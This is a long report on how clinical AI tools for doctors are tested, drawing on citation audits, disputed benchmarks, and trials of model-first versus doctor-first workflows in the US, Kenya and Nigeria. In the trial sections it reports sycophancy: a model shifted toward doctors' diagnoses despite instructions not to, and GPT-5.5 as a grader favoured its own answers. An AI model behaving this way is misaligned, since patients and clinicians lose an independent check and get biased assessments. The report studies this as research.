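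Retrieval seems to prevent most invented citations. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned to 150 standard prompts. They confirmed no invented citations and found attribution errors in three abstracts. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies published between 2024 and 2026, also reports that the service avoided invented citations.

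Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the sources supported the answers. Their totals average about 33 citations per answer, far more than a doctor is likely to open between patients. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors described checking references as reassuring. They also relied on their own knowledge, on gut feeling and on asking the model further questions. Asking further questions is a weak check, because the answers come from the same model that may have misinterpreted the paper.

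SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation, compared the medical statements in models' answers with the sources cited for them. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models with retrieval. Salesforce researchers found the same problem outside medicine when they put 303 queries to public AI search tools. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports that between about a quarter and nearly half of the claims in ordinary search answers lacked support, as did 97.5 percent of those in one "deep research" tool's long reports. These rates come from general questions and older systems, so they can't be applied to a current medical tool, but they do show that answers with real links can still contain many unsupported claims.

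A doctor has to read the cited passage to check that it supports the answer, because a working link can still mislead. The reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on a urological condition, found real sources that lacked the cited information. They also found links that led to the wrong source, though that source contained the information. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking an answer one claim at a time, because a long answer built on retrieved documents can still contain individual statements that contradict established knowledge. A sentence such as "reduce the dose by 25 percent and retest in five days" contains two claims, and a source may support only one.

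A citation can pass both checks and still be out of date. Guideline writers typically revise their documents every three to five years, but the AMA cites research in which at least 20 percent of recommendations were outdated within three years of publication. If an answer combines three recommendations of that age, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being outdated, the chance that at least one is outdated is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The 20 percent figure applies to guidelines, not to any tool's answers, which may draw on newer documents. Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent, but a recent paper can still repeat old advice or be retracted.

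Leaving out contrary evidence is the hardest failure to measure because checking the listed references cannot reveal it. A researcher would need to do a separate, thorough search and compare the results with the model's. In *Promise or Precaution*, 73 percent of answers did well on comprehensiveness, 15 points fewer than on accuracy, but this is only a hint that contrary evidence is missing. A doctor can ask the model for the best evidence against its recommendation, but searching a different database is a better test because it doesn't depend on what the model has already retrieved.

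### Tests of literature tools for doctors

Two studies published in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors should use a specialised tool or a general model. The earlier one began as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It used exam questions and HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI created. In the preprint, GPT-5 answered 96.2 percent of the exam questions correctly, and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, answered 89.6 percent correctly. On HealthBench, which measured agreement with expert judgement, GPT-5 scored 97.0 percent and OpenEvidence 74.3 percent.

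Those questions favour general models, whose training data may include the exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* raises this objection and points to OpenAI's role in HealthBench. After peer reviewers complained, the researchers added 100 questions based on real doctors' queries. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which tool had written it. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports that in the published version, newer general models again outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an AI version of a long-established reference work for doctors.

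OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, had been refused, and had not disclosed this conflict of interest. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, the senior researcher, stood by the study and told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce the study. The researchers had released their scoring guide and sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

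The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. Doctors in each question's specialty saw pairs of unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 and chose the better one on five measures. OpenEvidence ran the survey, collected the data and paid the graders, though none of the researchers works there. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2 percent) completed the evaluation.

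On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate (interval 18.4 to 30.8). Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller but still clear among graders without an OpenEvidence account. Even when OpenEvidence was compared with GPT-5.5, graders saw no difference in 40 percent of comparisons, while OpenEvidence won 45 percent and lost 15 percent.

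OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality. The graders in that analysis saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged the sources largely by what the text mentioned. Results were similar in a smaller group who did see citations. Graders took a median of about two minutes per pair of answers, which leaves little time to open any sources. The study shows which answers these doctors preferred, but it gives little evidence of how often a cited paper supported the claim.

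Length also affected the scores. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 percent of its pairs, yet every tool, including GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) found a general model ahead of two specialised tools. Seven German breast cancer specialists rated treatment plans for 20 invented patients without knowing which tool had written each plan. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 Thinking averaged 4.2 to 4.4 across six categories, OpenEvidence 2.5 to 2.9 and Prof. Valmed 2.3 to 2.6. Here the general model's plans were the longest, averaging 927 words, against 322 for OpenEvidence and 419 for Prof. Valmed. The researchers removed all citations before the rating, which took away one of the main reasons for using a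 specialised tool.

The two June studies may conflict partly because of the questions they used. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its real queries from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that scored higher was the kind whose users had supplied the real queries. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led by 14 points on a sample of HealthBench questions in Feng's study.

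Feng and colleagues also had the three general models grade the same pairs. The models usually agreed with the doctors on the best tool but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This weakens the benchmark part of the NYU study, which a panel of three AI models graded. The study's 100 human-graded questions are better evidence.

Smaller studies don't settle the question. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* found ChatGPT-4o 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for a leaking heart valve. But the confidence interval was 1.02 to 6.14, and OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-4o. The review of 11 OpenEvidence studies found the service strongest on structured questions that guidelines cover and less consistent on complicated cases.

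None of these results justifies trusting one kind of tool without checking it. A better reason to choose a specialised tool for a question like the warfarin one is that it provides real sources the doctor can open. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses on OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion.

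### Finding facts in a patient's record

A literature search looks for what usually happens to patients, but a search of one patient's record may have to find a single fact, mentioned once in unexpected words among hundreds of notes by dozens of people. A search for "warfarin" can miss a note that uses the brand name Coumadin or just "blood thinner". If the search gives the model only the few notes that best match the query, the model can write a confident summary without having received the important one.

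Doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's and edit it, so an error in a patient's record can reappear many times under new dates. Ten notes that list a penicillin allergy may all go back to a single mistaken entry. A model that treats them as ten separate observations will greatly overestimate the likelihood of the allergy. The doctor needs to find the earliest note that lists the allergy and see what the writer based that entry on.

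Copying also confuses dates. A clotting result has the date a nurse took the blood, the date the laboratory reported it and the date of every later note that quotes it. In the warfarin case, an old result could have looked current after being pasted into a recent note. A safer tool would take results from the laboratory system, sort them by sample date and show that date next to the number. If two entries conflict, it should show both.

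A model can also mistake the absence of a record for the absence of a disease. "No history of stomach bleeding" might mean that a doctor asked and the patient said no, or only that the search found nothing. Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *p* be the share of similar patients who have had a stomach bleed, and *s* the chance that the record mentions the bleed if there was one. If the record never lists a bleed that did not happen, the chance of a past bleed when the record is silent is:

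*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

With illustrative values of 10 percent for *p* and 95 percent for *s*, if the record doesn't mention a bleed, the risk that the patient had one is about 0.6 percent. If the patient has recently changed hospitals and *s* is only 60 percent, the risk is 4.3 percent. The doctor can ask the patient. The tool can help by separating "the record states that there was no bleed" from "the record does not mention one".

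The literature tests described above began with a question someone had already typed, so they don't measure any of these problems. Brodeur's emergency study used real records, but it tested diagnosis and did not measure how often the model would miss one allergy in ten years of notes or report a copied result as new.

*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a more cautious design, in which a model compares a record with a checklist from a guideline. A person can verify each item separately. Medical experts choose the guideline because the model was poor at suggesting the right one.

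Some doctors would accept these risks because the alternative is also unreliable. Jared Dashevsky, a trainee doctor in New York, told Ruprecht that an AI review of a long hospital stay is probably safer than a tired human jumping from note to note. He may be right, but a hospital would have to test this by checking the AI's review and the human's against a list of facts that careful reviewers had agreed on, and counting what each missed or got wrong.

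The doctor first has to use a tool that the hospital has approved for patient data. Doctors told Ruprecht that colleagues put patient information into unapproved chatbots. Some of these advertise "HIPAA compliance", referring to the US health privacy law. Iliana Peters, a lawyer who once led enforcement of the law, said companies should not use the term and that doctors are wrong to take it as permission to upload records.

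### Checking the warfarin answer

Suppose the tool answers the antibiotic question with three statements, each with a citation. The first is that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the INR, the result of the clotting test. The second is that the doctor should cut the warfarin dose by 25 percent when the antibiotic starts. The third is that the patient should have another INR test within five days.

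The doctor opens four passages. The label entries below summarise the drugs' US labels, while the study and the patient's result are invented:

| Passage | What the doctor finds | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions section of the antibiotic's label | It can lengthen clotting time in patients on warfarin, so doctors should retest | Supports the interaction and a repeat test, but gives no percentage |
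| Section on antibiotics in warfarin's label | Doctors should monitor the INR closely when an antibiotic starts or stops | Adds monitoring after the course ends, which the model left out |
| Methods and results of the study cited for the dose cut | Doctors cut doses by 10 to 20 percent and measured the INR, not bleeding | Does not support 25 percent |
| Patient's latest INR, with the date of the blood sample | 2.4, three days ago, within the usual target of 2 to 3 | Gives a current starting point |

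All the sources in the example are real, and they support two of the three statements. They don't support the 25 percent figure, which is the part that would have changed the prescription. The doctor also asked about bleeding, but the study measured whether the INR stayed in range, which is only indirect evidence about bleeding.

The doctor can now look for an antibiotic that would treat the infection but affect warfarin less. If there is none, the passages support testing the INR soon after the antibiotic starts and again after it stops. Any change in warfarin dose would depend on those results or on the hospital's warfarin protocol. The doctor should open that protocol too, because a national guideline or a local protocol may recommend reducing the dose early for some patients.

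Some findings would make the answer unusable, however good its references look:

- The latest INR is weeks old, or nobody can establish when the blood sample was taken.
- The passage behind the dose cut is about another blood thinner, such as apixaban, which doctors don't adjust by INR.
- The patient is already bleeding or has an INR well above the target. That needs urgent treatment, and the search was for a stable patient.
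- The record lists a serious reaction to sulfa antibiotics, in which case the doctor should not be considering this one at all.

Opening four passages takes a few minutes. A doctor in a hurry should first check the dose cut and the patient's latest INR, because an error in either could lead directly to the wrong dose.

### The AMA's policy on showing the evidence

The doctor could find the unsupported percentage only because the tool linked each statement to a source. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy on what such tools should show, but its delegates approved weaker wording than its experts had proposed.

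The Council on Science and Public Health wanted the AMA to promote transparency so that the quality, grading and sources of the evidence "are clearly conveyed to physicians", who could then verify a tool's recommendations. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the final text calls for "sufficient information to make sound clinical decisions", which "may include" the grading of the evidence and the data sources, depending on the tool. A tool that gave the 25 percent figure without a source might still satisfy the policy if its developer could argue that doctors had enough information without one.

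The AMA also agreed to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing, evaluating and validating evidence. Until those standards exist, "sufficient information" has no agreed meaning. The policy commits the AMA to promoting these aims but does not bind developers.

The delegates demanded more of the AI that health insurers use to refuse payment for care. According to Henry, the AMA will seek laws and regulations requiring insurers to disclose the tool's specific clinical logic, evidence-based sources and version history. The same information would help a doctor check a warfarin dose.

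The council had reason for some caution about explanations, since AMA's report cites research in which they made people rely more on AI even when it was wrong. The explanations made the output seem more reliable without helping anyone understand it better. A grade of "strong evidence" beside the 25 percent figure could have that effect on a doctor who never opened the study. A link to the exact passage is more useful, because the doctor can read it and see that the figure isn't there.

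## Choosing when the model gives its view

In the warfarin case, the model answered before the doctor had settled on a dose, so the doctor only had to judge its recommendation, and agreed with it. If the doctor had first written down the intended dose and the date of the latest clotting test, it would have been easier to notice that the model's advice was based on an old result.

Whether the doctor or the model answers first matters because of anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which radiologists anchored on software that read a scan before they did. The paper's own trial suggests that a model can also anchor on a doctor's opinion.

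### Three orders of work

The model can answer first. The doctor enters the case, reads the model's diagnoses or plan and then writes their own. This saves effort because the doctor starts from a list, which may include a disease they would not have thought of. But the doctor also sees any wrong suggestion before they have their own view to compare it with, and nobody can tell afterwards what they would have decided alone.

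The doctor can also answer first and have the model respond. This order usually takes longer, because the doctor does all the work of an unaided answer and then reads the model's comments. It keeps the model from influencing the doctor's first answer, though people can also anchor on their own first answers and defend them. If the software passes the doctor's answer to the model, a sycophantic model may simply agree with it.

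The doctor and the model can also each answer without seeing the other's answer until both have finished. The model then lists where they agree and differ. This should produce two independent opinions, but it probably takes the most effort, since the doctor has to make a full assessment and then resolve every disagreement.

### The "tool to teammate" trial

Several members of Goh's team ran this trial because doctors with GPT-4 had scored so far below GPT-4 alone. They suspected that the gap was partly due to how doctors used the model. They wrote a long set of instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed routine with the doctor, and did not retrain the model.

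Seventy US doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and a little over half were still in training. They worked through the written cases from Goh's diagnosis trial, with the same time limit and scoring. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors to either the model-first group (27 doctors) or the doctor-first group (43 doctors).

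Doctors in the model-first group pasted the case into the system, which returned five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. They then wrote their own answers and could ask for a comparison with the system's.

Doctors in the doctor-first group answered using their usual reference works and search engines, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system gave its own analysis, immediately followed by a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the model or both, with a short critique of each. The doctors then had to decide whether to revise their original answers. Both groups could also question the system freely.

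| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Scores were 6.8 points higher than with usual resources when the doctor went first (interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points higher when the model went first (4.7 to 15). The 3-point gap between the two orders could be chance, because a trial of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points. As in the earlier trials, neither pair scored higher than the model alone.

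The two orders differed more on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would lead to action. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (interval 1.1 to 16) than doctors who answered first. The doctors who answered first also gained from the model here, scoring higher after consulting it in 52 cases and lower in 12.

Model-first doctors took about ten and a half minutes per case and doctor-first doctors about eleven and a half, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the doctor-first instructions. A third of the doctor-first group asked the system nothing further after reading its analysis, though all of them still changed something in their answers. In the model-first group, 11 percent asked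 nothing further.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's trial to how they set up the collaboration. The model alone scored no higher than it had in Goh's trial, which supports their view by ruling out a stronger model as the explanation. But only 8 percent of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in Goh's trial, and no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. The 75 percent baseline also came from the doctor-first group's first answers, so that group's improvement includes whatever they would have gained from a second look at the case without a model. The new routine probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much.

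### When the model follows the doctor

When the doctor answered first, the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, and its own list seems to have shifted towards them. The scores don't show this weakness.

The researchers examined 58 cases, half from each group, and counted how often the model's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial ones. This happened in 1 of 29 cases when the model answered first and in 14 of 29 when it had already received the doctor's list. Complete overlap on next steps rose from 7 cases to 15. The model sometimes drifted toward the doctor's answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. The researchers thought of this comparison only after the trial, and the sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss as chance.

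Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether to raise a warfarin dose. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor is right 75 percent of the time and the model 85 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 68 percent of such questions and be right in 94 percent of those cases.

If the model copies the doctor's answer half the time, the two agree on 84 percent of questions but are right on only 83 percent of those. The model agrees with the doctor more often, but the doctor has less reason to be reassured when it does. The share of questions on which the model gives the right answer after the doctor has given the wrong one falls from 21 to 11 percent.

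Software can prevent this by sending the model the case alone, saving its answer, and only then sending it the doctor's answer for comparison. The trial did not test fully separate answers, because in one group the doctor had seen the model's answer and in the other the model had received the doctor's.

The comparison was not reliable either. The system left it out in 10 percent of doctor-first cases. In a model-first case, it reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F, which is below the usual threshold. The doctor noticed and the model's reply acknowledged the error, but a doctor who had read the model's summary more closely than the case might have missed it.

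### A background check in Nairobi

A doctor in a trial can spend eleven minutes on a diagnosis without a patient in the room. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried a form of the doctor-first order with real patients. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. One officer described seeing five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

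Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs by itself. When a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

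- Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Even after a red warning, the clinician can leave the plan as it is.

Penda struggled with the timing. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Slow responses caused the same problem, so Penda chose GPT-4o over models that reason for longer and cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

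Penda also had to decide how serious a problem should be before the tool interrupted a clinician. Early versions gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the rule behind those warnings. When a tool interrupts too often, clinicians stop reading its warnings, including the important ones.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a warning that helped catch a heart defect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow warning to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri said she finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong.

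### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. With OpenAI, it then compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). This is equivalent to avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

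These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool and in about half of visits with it. Those rates are startling, and they depend on who is judging. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.

The raters also saw only the notes, so clinicians who wrote more could appear to have done more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

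The tool helped only when clinicians acted on its warnings. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen. At first the share was between 35 and 40 percent in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made almost no difference.

Penda responded by having respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showing each clinician their rank among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. In the month before this campaign, treatment errors had been only 4 percent lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

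Clinicians with AI Consult also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, but changed little in the other group. Their visits were longer, though, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

Patients reported little difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The gap could be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60 percent of patients.

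### The trial that measured treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, whose main outcome was the patient's recovery. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Of the 103 clinical officers who treated them, 52 had AI Consult.

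Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Staff who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The interval around this estimate ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

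Michigan Public reports the adjusted figure as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, but adds that this was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. Adjustment was reasonable because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another supplied 90 with it and 585 without. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence that the tool prevents failures.

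The notes did improve with AI Consult. Across the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so this trial did not find the large increase in time that the earlier study found.

The improvement is harder to find in specific decisions. The researchers saw no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria treatment or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but if officers were making much better plans overall, at least some of the comparisons should have shown a difference.

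### Why better plans may not change outcomes

Treatment failure was rare in both groups. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says that detecting modest effects on hospitalisation or death could take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

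A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a useful tool could have an effect this small. Suppose the failure rate is 2 percent, a quarter of failures come from mistakes the model can catch, clinicians act on half of its warnings about them, and acting in time prevents half of those failures. The tool then prevents 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 failures per 100 patients, and the rate falls to 1.875 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, a trial would need about 190,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

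Many patients also recover whatever the clinician does. About 60 percent of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many common infections clear up without treatment. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, made this point in the University of Birmingham announcement. If an officer writes a better plan for a cold, the note improves but the patient recovers at about the same speed.

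Other patients would need much longer to benefit. Treating high blood pressure mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later, so 14 days of follow-up could not capture the gain. Some measures can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 versus 12.3 percent). Korom and colleagues suggest that whether patients seek care elsewhere depends on whether they feel they got the medicine they needed. A patient who is rightly refused an antibiotic may therefore be dissatisfied and go to another clinic.

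Clinicians also ignored many of the warnings. In the 2026 trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 72 percent of cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a related study, found that the risks in a clinician's first notes had been fully dealt with in only 8 percent of encounters, and that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial advice at different rates.

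Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so it probably had less room for improvement than a clinic without such a programme. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit to patients over two weeks is probably modest. The evidence supports that conclusion but does not show whether the plans themselves were much better.

### A second examination in Nigeria

Someone reading a note can't see what the clinician failed to ask or record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by having a doctor examine the same patients. They studied 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have less training than doctors, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

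Each health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. An on-site doctor then independently saw and treated the patient, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. The doctor later rated both plans without being told which followed the model's advice. Patients with relevant symptoms also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

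In response to the advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, diagnoses for 41 percent and tests for 33 percent. After 95 percent of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The on-site doctors saw almost no improvement. Three academic doctors, who read the notes of 59 patients without meeting them, saw a good deal:

| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before advice | Change after advice |
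|---|---|---|---|
| On-site doctors | 450 | 64% | 0.9 points lower (could be chance) |
| On-site doctors | 59 | 93% | 3.6 points lower (could be chance) |
| Academic doctors | The same 59 | 63% | 15.8 points lower |

(The 450 patients come from the part of the study in which the researchers had properly randomised the order of the plans. They chose the 59 because the on-site doctor had rated the original plan as harmful or seen a large change between the two.)

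Much of the disagreement seems to involve patients with high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academic doctors gave them more credit for this than the on-site doctors did. The academics may have better understood the long-term risk. The on-site doctors, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more treatment would work or thought that another problem was more urgent.

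The laboratory results don't depend on either group's opinion. After receiving the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. Of the 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests they added, only one of each was positive. The advice did not significantly reduce missed cases or wrong treatment for any of the three conditions.

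To find out why, the researchers compared each of the model's suggestions with the on-site doctor's plan. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. Just over half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The health workers weren't much good at telling the two kinds apart. They followed about 37 percent of the suggestions that moved towards the doctor's plan and 34 percent of those that moved away from it, which would make *c* and *w* almost equal in the pair-accuracy formula.

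Missing information explains a little of this. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

In both the Nigerian and Kenyan studies, clinicians liked the advice, and doctors who read the notes preferred the assisted ones. Neither Penda study found a clear benefit for patients. The studies differ on whether better-rated notes mean better decisions. Korom and colleagues take the raters' results to show fewer errors in care, while the Nigerian results suggest that some of the improvement may disappear when the rater has met the patient.

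The Nigerian results don't prove that this happened at Penda. The Nigerian health workers had different training from Penda's officers and no coaching campaign, and the model commented on every plan, without a green signal for the ones that needed no change. The on-site doctors were also an imperfect standard, since they ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia. Abaluck and colleagues' study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its method is still the better one for judging a plan, but nobody has yet used it at Penda.

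### Which order a clinic should choose

Scores for final diagnoses and next steps are highest when the model gives its view first, and this order may save a little time. It suits questions that the model reliably answers better than the clinician and where mistakes are easy to spot, such as what a guideline recommends. It is a poor choice when the answer depends on an examination, because the clinician may look mainly for what the model has suggested. The same risk arises when a model drafts a whole note or letter for approval.

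Having the doctor answer before seeing the model's view takes more effort, but it leaves a record of what the doctor thought. Everett and colleagues could count 52 improved answers and 12 worse ones only because the doctors had given their own answers before consulting the model. A clinic can do the same count on its own cases and stop using the tool for questions on which it does more harm than good. It should also check whether the software shows the model the doctor's answer, because agreement between them is then much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

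For a busy clinic, a background check like Penda's is the most practical version of this order. Most visits need no extra step from the clinician, and the Kenyan trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. The clinic needs staff to adjust the warnings, coach clinicians and follow up the warnings they ignore. Penda's own figures suggest that without this work, clinicians would carry on much as before. A clinic should also have someone re-examine a sample of patients, as the Nigerian team did, because satisfied clinicians and tidier notes are weak evidence of better care.

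Having the doctor and the model answer separately makes the most sense for decisions that are both dangerous and hard to check, such as explaining an unusual set of symptoms. The case for this is mostly theoretical, since none of these studies kept both answers hidden until the end. Separate answers would also take too long for every visit.

A warfarin dose is dangerous to get wrong but quick to check, so checking it in the background should be enough. The doctor enters the dose and the clotting result it is based on, and the software compares that result with the laboratory's latest dated result. If the result is old, a red warning should appear as soon as the doctor leaves the medicines field, while the patient is still in the room and can have a new blood test.

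## Having the doctor approve what the model writes

At Penda, clinicians wrote the plan and the model commented on it. In some other health organisations, the model writes a reply, a report or a treatment plan, and a doctor corrects and signs it. The main appeal is saving doctors time. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, a primary care doctor typically spends an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that patient messages rose by 157 percent during the Covid-19 pandemic and have stayed high since.

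The doctor's approval also has a legal purpose. Regulators generally reserve diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals, so the doctor's signature lets a model do most of this work while the doctor remains accountable for the decision. Whether approval makes the patient safer depends on what the doctor does before signing.

### How guardrailed AMIE works

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that questions patients by text chat and works out a diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version that takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests or lifestyle, that is specific to one patient. A doctor reviews the case later, and the patient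 gets no diagnosis or plan until the doctor authorises it.

Three programs, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, divide the work:

1. The first talks to the patient. It collects the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has heard and invites corrections.
2. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities.
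3. The third writes a note in the four parts that doctors commonly use: what the patient reports, what someone has measured, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Google designed this screen with ten outpatient doctors, all of whom wanted to be able to read the original conversation.

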